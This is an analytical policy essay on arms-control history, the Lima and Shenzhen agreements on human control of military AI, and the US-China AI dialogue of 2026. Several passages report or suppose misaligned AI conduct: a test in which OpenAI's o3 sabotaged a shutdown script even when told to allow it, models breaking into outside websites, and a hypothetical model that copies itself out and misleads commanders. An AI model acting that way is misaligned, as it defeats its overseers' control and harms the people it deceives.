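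The next summit, at Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986, came much closer to a large agreement. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic nuclear forces and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe if Reagan kept SDI research inside laboratories for ten years. The two agreed on zero such missiles in Europe and 100 each in Asia. By the last session they were discussing the abolition of ballistic missiles or perhaps of all nuclear weapons; Hunt and Reynolds note that it is unclear from the minutes which. They parted without an agreement because neither would give way on the word "laboratories". On the flight home, Gorbachev told his team that he would in no sense call the meeting a failure, though The Cipher Brief recalls that he later spoke of a sense of personal failure.

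In February 1987 the Soviet leadership stopped insisting that Washington accept the whole package, and in April Gorbachev agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and let each other's inspectors in, sometimes without notice. The weapons made up only about 5 per cent of total nuclear stocks, by Hunt and Reynolds's estimate, but the superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their arsenals.

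Larger cuts took longer to negotiate. In their joint statement at the Washington summit, Reagan and Gorbachev told negotiators to build on the 50 per cent reductions discussed at Reykjavik, according to another Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. The US Navy's refusal to give up its sea-launched cruise missiles then helped delay the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until July 31, 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under agreed counting rules.

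Both countries kept building weapons after the statement. The United States began deploying the ten-warhead MX missile in 1986, and the Soviet Union its ten-warhead SS-24 the following year. By later estimates, their combined stockpiles peaked at more than 60,000 warheads in 1986, the year after the two leaders promised not to seek superiority. Reagan never accepted new limits on SDI. After Reykjavik, his administration also stopped observing SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty that capped strategic weapons.

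### Whether the words did the work

Supporters of the sentence see it as the start of the process that led to the treaties. The European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?* says it "paved the way" for the INF Treaty and START and built confidence between the two sides. The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) calls the whole joint statement an important milestone toward ending the Cold War. Duke Today's *The Geneva Cold War Summit* (2015) goes further and treats it as a signal that the nuclear arms race was ending, which is hard to reconcile with the stockpiles of 1986.

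The treaties came after the 1985 statement, but so did a year of near-deadlock. Showing that the statement helped would require finding someone who acted differently because of it. Gorbachev is the most likely candidate. He had to persuade a suspicious military and party leadership that the Soviet Union could safely own fewer weapons than its rivals feared, and a signed statement that the American president thought nuclear war unwinnable was useful to him. He certainly publicised it, but it did not win over his generals. A year later, he told the Politburo that they were "hissing among themselves" that he was disarming the country. He dealt with them instead by retiring about 150 senior officers, using the embarrassment caused when a West German teenager landed a light aircraft in Red Square in May 1987.

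The participants later gave more credit to the meeting than to the joint statement. Shultz thought the big story of Geneva was that the two men "had hit it off as human beings", and Gorbachev remembered a "spark of electric mutual trust". The National Security Archive similarly concludes from the documents that Gorbachev learned that SDI came from Reagan's abhorrence of nuclear war, and that Reagan learned that Gorbachev's fear of weapons in space was genuine. Both could have learned this without issuing a statement, although the prospect of one kept their officials bargaining through the night.

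Hunt and Reynolds mention the sentence only briefly in their history of the four summits. They explain Gorbachev's concessions mainly by the state of the Soviet economy, 20 or 30 per cent of which went to the military, and by his wish to pay for reform at home. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 added urgency. The concession that made the INF Treaty possible came after his adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev pointed out that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that the package was limiting Soviet options.

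Gorbachev's reasoning before Reykjavik complicates attempts to apply the 1985 wording to a race. He warned his advisers that if the Soviet Union did not compromise, it would be pulled into an arms race beyond its power, "and we will lose this race". Although he thought nobody could win a nuclear war, he wanted to stop the arms race partly because he expected the United States to win it.

American accounts tend to credit both strength and diplomacy. The historian Kieninger argues that the INF Treaty first required NATO's deployment of new missiles in 1983, because Moscow would not otherwise have reduced its own. Shultz told The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that the administration resumed talks after the 1984 election "from a position of strength". *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World* (2021) adds that Shultz had been opening channels to Moscow long before Gorbachev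 came to power. The deployments cannot be the whole explanation, since Moscow first responded to them by leaving the talks. But Soviet fear of the new missiles, which Gorbachev compared to a gun at the temple, gave him a strong reason to bargain over them.

Verification also meant that neither government had to rely on the other's declared beliefs about nuclear war, because its own inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed. Reagan answered Gorbachev's offers at Reykjavik with the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and in 1987 Gorbachev proposed more intrusive inspections than the Americans were willing to accept in return.

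On this evidence, the sentence probably helped Gorbachev a little, since he already wanted to change course. He would have needed to cut military spending anyway, and it is difficult to name a concession that depended on the sentence.

### Similar words in the 1970s

Reagan's officials had a recent reason to distrust declarations of this kind. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on May 29, 1972. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontation and prevent nuclear war, and acknowledged that seeking unilateral advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with those aims. On June 22, 1973, they added the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, a formal agreement of unlimited duration that required the two governments to consult urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear conflict.

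The first test came four months later, during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might intervene alone and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. The two governments exchanged messages and the crisis passed, but each had also tried to frighten the other. The Soviet Union went on to support Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 and invade Afghanistan in 1979. In a briefing paper prepared for Reagan days before Geneva, the White House blamed the failure of the 1970s understandings on Moscow's "unrelenting pursuit of unilateral advantage", which Brezhnev had renounced in writing. Soviet officials could make the same complaint about American conduct in the Middle East.

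The 1973 agreement was stronger in form than the 1985 sentence and more specific about what to do in a crisis, yet relations worsened after 1973 and improved after 1985, so the wording cannot explain the difference. Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal and freedom to support revolutions abroad, and saw no conflict between that and preventing nuclear war. Gorbachev wanted to leave Afghanistan and spend less on weapons. Two episodes under different leaders are weak evidence, but they suggest that anyone judging a declaration should look first at what the signatories wanted before they signed it.

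### Reaffirmations, threats and build-ups

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at their Moscow summit in 1988, calling it their "solemn conviction" in the joint statement that Alpha History reproduces. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin revived it in Geneva on June 16, 2021. According to the European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought*, Putin and Xi Jinping also reaffirmed it, leaving France and Britain as the only recognised nuclear powers that had not. A commentary for the European Leadership Network that year called the formula "trivial" if taken literally, but described French and British resistance as a sign of how far some nuclear states had drifted from what countries without the weapons expected.

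All five governments affirmed the sentence on January 3, 2022. The *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, also says that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". China and the United States had therefore both endorsed the wording that campaigners now want to adapt for AI.

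Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after signing the five-power statement. Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen, and within days he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. By outside estimates, China had about 350 warheads when it signed the statement and about 600 three years later. The United States has continued to replace its missiles, submarines and bombers.

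Strictly speaking, none of this contradicted the sentence. A leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still use other people's fear of one to keep them out of a conventional war. The threat may work better if everyone agrees that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Putin could also describe his threats as deterrence, which the 2022 statement permits. However, the statement's full title also included a promise to avoid arms races, which is hard to reconcile with the build-ups since then.

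Fear of retaliation would explain why there has been no nuclear war since 1945, with or without a declaration. The 1985 sentence has given other governments agreed words to quote when a nuclear power makes threats, but it did not prevent the threats or slow the build-ups.

### What Reagan and Gorbachev had that an AI declaration would need

Reagan and Gorbachev were talking about nuclear war, a catastrophe people could picture. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within living memory, and Shultz had been a Marine on a troop ship when he heard the news. Scientists had been warning since 1983 that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet. After Chernobyl, Gorbachev told the Politburo, "Just a puff and we can all feel what nuclear war would be like."

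Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control. The nearest evidence comes from experiments and from much weaker systems, such as the company models that broke into outside websites in 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. A contrived test is much weaker evidence than a destroyed city, and two presidents might read the same result very differently. But doubt about the catastrophe is only one obstacle to an agreement, since Dodge and Hochberg accept that such behaviour makes the spread of the technology dangerous and still oppose any arms control agreement with China.

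Dodge and Hochberg object mainly to the second condition, that the two sides could count the weapons. American negotiators in the 1980s proposed limiting each side to 4,500 ballistic missile warheads and 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles, according to a paper at the Reagan Library. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins in a single day, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. They think the real competition is over chips, electricity and engineers, and doubt that inspectors could enforce limits on any of them. Even the existing American controls on chips have gaps, and a Reuters review that they cite found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

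The contrast with AI is real but easy to exaggerate, because nuclear weapons were also difficult to count. The Americans refused to put missile warheads and cruise missiles under one limit, because missiles arrive in minutes and bombers take hours, and the argument over cruise missiles at sea lasted until 1991. Governments could count large data centres, but checking what happens inside them would be much harder. Inspectors could verify the INF Treaty by watching missiles being cut up, but there is no equivalent for a dangerous model, which a company may have copied elsewhere.

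Ownership is another difference. The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads and employed the people who would fire them, whereas private companies own the leading American AI systems and sell access to them around the world. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company chose which defenders would get early access, a decision that a government would have made in the nuclear case. Chinese companies answer more directly to the Communist Party, but they too have customers, and some publish models that anyone can download.

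Reagan met resistance within his own government, even though it owned the weapons. He admitted to Gorbachev in December 1987 that both of them had "problems with bureaucracy". The navy would not give up its cruise missiles, and the Pentagon helped to block any compromise on SDI. An American president would probably find it even harder to restrain AI companies, which he neither owns nor commands.

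Reagan and Gorbachev issued their statement while arms talks were already under way. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had agreed on the aims of these new talks in January 1985, and delegations had been meeting in Geneva since March. Both sides had proposed deep cuts before the summit, so the leaders could tell their negotiators to go faster. Those negotiators had inherited definitions, counting rules and personal contacts from earlier talks that began in 1969. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI only in 2026, and their experts do not yet share a definition of loss of control.

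## Agreements on human control of weapons, 2024 and 2026

Washington and Beijing had no regular AI dialogue in 2024, but Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a limited agreement on AI when they met in Lima on November 16, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", a standard so vague that any government can claim to meet it already.

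Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

China's foreign ministry published its own account, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints beside the American one. The Chinese text begins with Xi's review of four years of relations and the principles that should guide them. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* notes that the line on nuclear weapons comes in the last sentence of the main body, and suggests that this placement may reflect Chinese reluctance. The American readout largely repeated the one from the leaders' 2023 meeting in California, so the line was its main news. The placement in the Chinese text is weak evidence of Xi's view of the line. It matters more that both governments published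 it, because neither can now say that the other made it up.

This obvious sentence may have taken more than a year to negotiate partly because it concerned nuclear weapons. GZERO Media describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has also consistently refused three-way talks with Washington and Moscow on reducing arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. Beijing may have had no objection to keeping humans in charge but disliked discussing its nuclear forces with the Americans. If so, the long negotiation is a poor guide to how long a sentence on loss of control would take, since that sentence would not concern China's arsenal.

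### What the Lima sentence covers

The sentence applies to the moment when a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Before then, satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, and someone judges whether it is an attack. Intelligence analysts assess what the enemy intends, planners select targets and prepare options, and advisers recommend one. The sentence covers none of these steps, so either government could hand all of them to AI without breaking its commitment. Dawn's headline, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), was much broader than the text.

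American policy was also broader than the Lima sentence. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and intelligence that come before the decision, and "executing" covers the work of the crews who carry it out. The Lima sentence contains neither word, so Biden agreed with Xi on less than his own government had adopted two years before, perhaps because Beijing would accept only the shorter wording.

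A hypothetical case shows how much the difference could matter. An AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports that twelve missiles will hit the country's missile fields in 15 minutes. It puts the chance that the attack is real at 97 per cent and ranks three possible responses. The system is in its third year of service and has never been wrong, but nobody has time to check the raw data. The president has six minutes to decide and orders the first response on the list. A human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the two leaders said a human should. But the president knew only what the system reported about the attack, and would have given a different order if the report had been different.

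Suppose that such systems raise a false alarm about once in ten years, while a real attack comes once in a thousand years. There would be about a hundred false alarms for every real one, so an alarm would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real, and the 97 per cent shown on the screen would be far too high. Three years without an alarm would not have revealed the problem. To have a chance of catching the error, a president would need something besides the assessment, such as a separate radar or an officer who knows how such systems fail.

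Something similar happened in the Soviet Union in September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's job was early warning, and he had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so a government could replace him with software without violating the literal wording of the Lima sentence.

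The two governments have not agreed that "control" means more than giving the order, though the sentence could reasonably be read to mean that a president who cannot question the machine does not have control. The US Defense Department has defined a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. Biden and Xi used neither term, and a government could argue that an officer with time to cancel an automatic launch has it under control. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what states mean by any of these terms.

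The sentence leaves out the steps where armed forces most want to use AI. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support analysis and planning in Iran. Those uses are not nuclear, but SIPRI reports that AI is also entering nuclear and related systems, where it can improve warning and targeting and speed up decisions, and where new vulnerabilities could make accidental escalation more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

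Sullivan called the Lima agreement a starting point and said the two militaries would need to do significant work to fill in the details, the Lowy Institute reports. By July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

### Two policies that did not depend on each other

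The two governments could agree because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Neither made its policy depend on the other's. If the United States discovered that a Chinese computer could order a nuclear launch, it would have good reason to be alarmed but no obvious reason to give an American computer the same power. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the United States destroyed its intermediate-range missiles because the Soviet Union was destroying its own, and would have stopped if the Soviet Union had.

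American conduct since Lima supports this account. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress endorsed "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration, which has reversed much of Biden's AI policy, restated the commitment in May 2026 and said it applied "in all cases". The Arms Control Association factsheet quotes both texts, and neither quotation makes the policy conditional on China's actions.

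A statement like this needs no inspectors, because neither side gives anything up in exchange for the other's promise. For the same reason, it is hard to name anything either government did differently after Lima. If they believed the statement, some planners who feared that the other side was automating its forces may have found it reassuring.

Other nuclear powers have made similar statements on their own. The factsheet covers seven states, excluding Israel and North Korea, and finds a "broad but loose consensus" among them.

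| State | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
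| Russia | Report for the 2026 NPT review conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
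| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Only the American, British and French texts mention the information that goes into a decision. India's and Pakistan's texts are about as narrow as the Lima sentence. Russia accepts human control in general but opposes writing "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. A proposal to put "loss of control" into an official text would probably meet the same objection.

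China's wording covers "all relevant weapons systems", apparently including non-nuclear ones, and says that humans must bear the ultimate responsibility. Beijing published it a year before Xi's talks with Trump in Shenzhen, where an American official said the two leaders had agreed on something very similar.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back in Washington, told the television channel CNBC that an understanding on military AI was among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

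- humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"SI" is the administration's "super intelligence", so Bessent was talking about existing systems as well as future ones.

The first version covers every military decision. Taken literally, it would rule out the guns on American and Chinese warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which are often too fast for a sailor to respond to. The second avoids this by covering only major actions. The third is narrower still and covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

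Bessent did not say what "major" means. A nuclear strike or an invasion must count. It is less clear whether the term covers smaller or faster actions, such as an AI system shutting down part of a rival's power grid in retaliation for a cyberattack, or a swarm of drones sinking a patrol boat in disputed waters. Either could start a war, yet a government could plausibly describe either as minor beforehand. Udinmwen observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Officials could discuss the question in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz reported in September.

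"Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima sentence. The president in the invented case above was certainly involved.

### What Beijing published

In Beijing's account of the meeting, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

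The longer Chinese-language state media report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes the same line from Xi and also does not mention military decisions. It adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence"). Xi's remarks use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, although the White House had said two months earlier, in September, that both leaders would adopt the new name.

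Bessent may still have been right. Readouts leave things out, and Xi would have had little reason to refuse, since China's white paper already said much the same. Reuters reports that Trump was vaguer, saying only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. In Lima both governments published the same point, but no joint text of the Shenzhen understanding has appeared, and the evidence for it is what one American official told a television interviewer.

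Xi and Trump did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration does not mention AI.

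Trump and Xi have put their own names to the sentence that campaigners want to adapt. They did so on the day they reportedly reached an understanding about AI, but kept the declaration and the understanding separate. This may be because Putin also joined the declaration, while the talk about AI was between Trump and Xi. The three governments could still agree on a text when they wanted one, though it was modest. Putin told reporters that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters, and the promised dialogue on nuclear risks has no date. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but said that "much more than rhetoric" was needed.

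Bessent also said that the understanding on AI would not affect competition. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the two presidents met, the Commerce Department had again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

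### The military AI declaration that both countries declined

In February 2026, nine months before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China both declined to sign a broader declaration on military AI. About 35 of the 85 countries at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the declaration. Its principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

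This was a change for the United States, which had endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the previous REAIM summit, held in South Korea in 2024. The blueprint includes the wider wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association factsheet.

Washington and Beijing had both endorsed human responsibility elsewhere, so they could hardly have objected to that principle. They may have disliked the practical parts, such as testing and risk assessment, because outsiders could later ask about them. Or they may have disliked the forum, where smaller countries had a large say in rules for weapons that the two powers are building. In either case, the two countries are more likely to accept a short sentence agreed between their presidents than a detailed text negotiated among dozens of governments.

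### Control of weapons and loss of control

The 2024 Lima agreement is good evidence that an American and a Chinese president can agree on a published sentence about AI, even when relations are poor. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on the sentence campaigners want. In Lima the two leaders described how their own armed forces should use machines, which governments decide for themselves and can put into orders. The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent reported it correctly, extends the same idea to other weapons.

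Loss of control is a different problem. If an AI model copied itself out of a company's data centre and began breaking into other networks, both governments could still have kept their agreements, because no commander would have delegated anything to it. Neither agreement would require them to warn each other, help shut the system down or stop the company from training another. Keeping humans in charge of launches would make it harder for such a system to start a nuclear war directly, but the system could still feed false information to the humans who give the orders.

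## What Washington and Beijing have said about losing control of AI

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, issued the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit on November 1, 2023, three years before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The signatories warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse of the most advanced AI systems, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

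This sentence from the 2023 declaration is probably the plainest statement about loss of control that both governments have signed. It is still cautious, describing risks that "may arise" and covering misuse alongside loss of control. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that worried them most. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, so Xi did not commit himself personally, and the declaration doesn't mention a race between countries. Still, Beijing accepted the words "control" and "alignment" in the English text, and anyone drafting a new statement could build on that wording.

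At each of the next two summits in the series, only one of the two governments signed the joint statement. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed a ministerial statement that described the danger more specifically, citing models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

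Bilateral talks had also stalled. After Biden and Xi agreed to hold them, delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to revive their talks with a new round on AI safety during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Beall had wanted the summit to produce a sentence acknowledging shared AI risk. The agreement falls short of that, because governments can discuss a risk without agreeing that they share it. The former American officials in Chow's article defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about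 China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An official could support the talks for that reason and still reject the claim that nobody can win an uncontrolled AI race.

Trade negotiators did much of the preparation for the next summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic consultations a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. According to Berkowitz, Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents. The exchanges may also explain why, when the two governments later set up a dialogue, they announced a date for its "next" exchange rather than its first.

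Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. Late on the last evening, the White House published its account of what the leaders agreed, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in full. Xinhua published Beijing's account, a list of eight results, the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

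| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of results |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
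| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders will use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The passages are so similar that diplomats must have agreed on the wording before each government published its own version. In practice this is close to a joint text, and it shows that the two governments can agree on several sentences about AI within one visit. They did so partly by leaving out anything contentious. Neither version names any risks, although the Center for American Progress had asked for a statement of concern about misalignment and loss of control at this meeting. The dialogue's only stated purpose is to exchange views, and that could go on for years without the two governments reaching a shared position.

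The incident channel is more concrete. Bessent has said that either government should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But nobody has explained in public how the channel will work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The break-in by OpenAI's AI at Hugging Face, which Chinese developers also use, would make a good test case. Under the September texts, an American official could treat it as an AI incident and call Beijing, or as a matter for the two companies.

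The Chinese list also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum to AI. The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight results, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The order may not reflect Beijing's priorities, but it does not suggest that the dialogue concerned a possible catastrophe.

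### "SI" and "AI"

The United States calls the dialogue the "SI Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Yonhap reports that he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and that he said all American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. In an executive order of September 29, he told federal agencies to make this change without altering the legal definition of AI, according to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Both names therefore cover the same technology, including systems already in use.

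The two governments give different accounts of Xi's opinion of "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a repost from Al Jazeera, quotes a post in which Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Within a day, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Beijing kept "AI" in its own list and was still using the term in November.

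The difference did no harm in September, because everyone knew what the dialogue was about. In a declaration on human control, the double meaning of "super intelligence" could cause trouble, because Chinese researchers also use *chaoji zhineng* for hypothetical superintelligence. If a current model escaped from a data centre, American officials could think the declaration covered it while Chinese officials thought it did not. A one-line definition in both languages would prevent this, though it would make the declaration less quotable.

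### The November exchange

On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the United States and China had launched the dialogue. "Launched" can mean that officials have met or only that they have agreed to meet. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming and reported that Bessent expected them to address the safety of advanced AI. Three days later, just after the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) did not confirm that the talks had taken place.

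Yonhap suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place on November 19, and its known results are limited. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI, shared a strong interest in it and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI concerned the use of weapons. China's readout includes Xi's view that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention a session of the dialogue.

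The two presidents also had tariffs, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so their conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. As of December 5, 2026, neither government appeared to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result for a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, as governments sometimes do at the start of sensitive talks, or the meeting may have been delayed past November.

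### What each side has said about winning

Trump's public remarks on AI have mostly been about coming first. The slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" contradicts the claim that nobody can win an uncontrolled race, and the administration's main policy document, from July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. It compares the contest to the space race and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The document does recommend research into how to interpret and control AI systems, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, but it treats control as a way to help America win.

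Over the autumn of 2026 Trump became somewhat more willing to talk about danger:

- On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- Later that month, Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development, ChinaTechNews reports.
- In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
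- On November 19, the day of the conversation with Xi about minimum guardrails, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump's November remarks are consistent with each other. He will accept precautions that let the United States keep its lead over China, but not strong regulation. That condition could give supporters of a declaration some encouragement. If both countries adopted the same precaution, neither would fall behind the other because of it, so a joint promise would meet the condition more easily than an American law would. The "hoax" remark is a greater obstacle, because a president who thinks that nobody could lose control of AI on a catastrophic scale has no reason to accept that an uncontrolled race has no winner. Trump has not withdrawn that remark, though by speaking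 of managing "bad elements" he concedes that there are some.

Xi has spoken about control of AI more often than Trump has. In a July 2026 speech he called for keeping it under human control, four months before the similar line in Shenzhen. Chinese documents also describe the danger in much more detail than Trump has in public. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework whose list of future risks includes AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from people.

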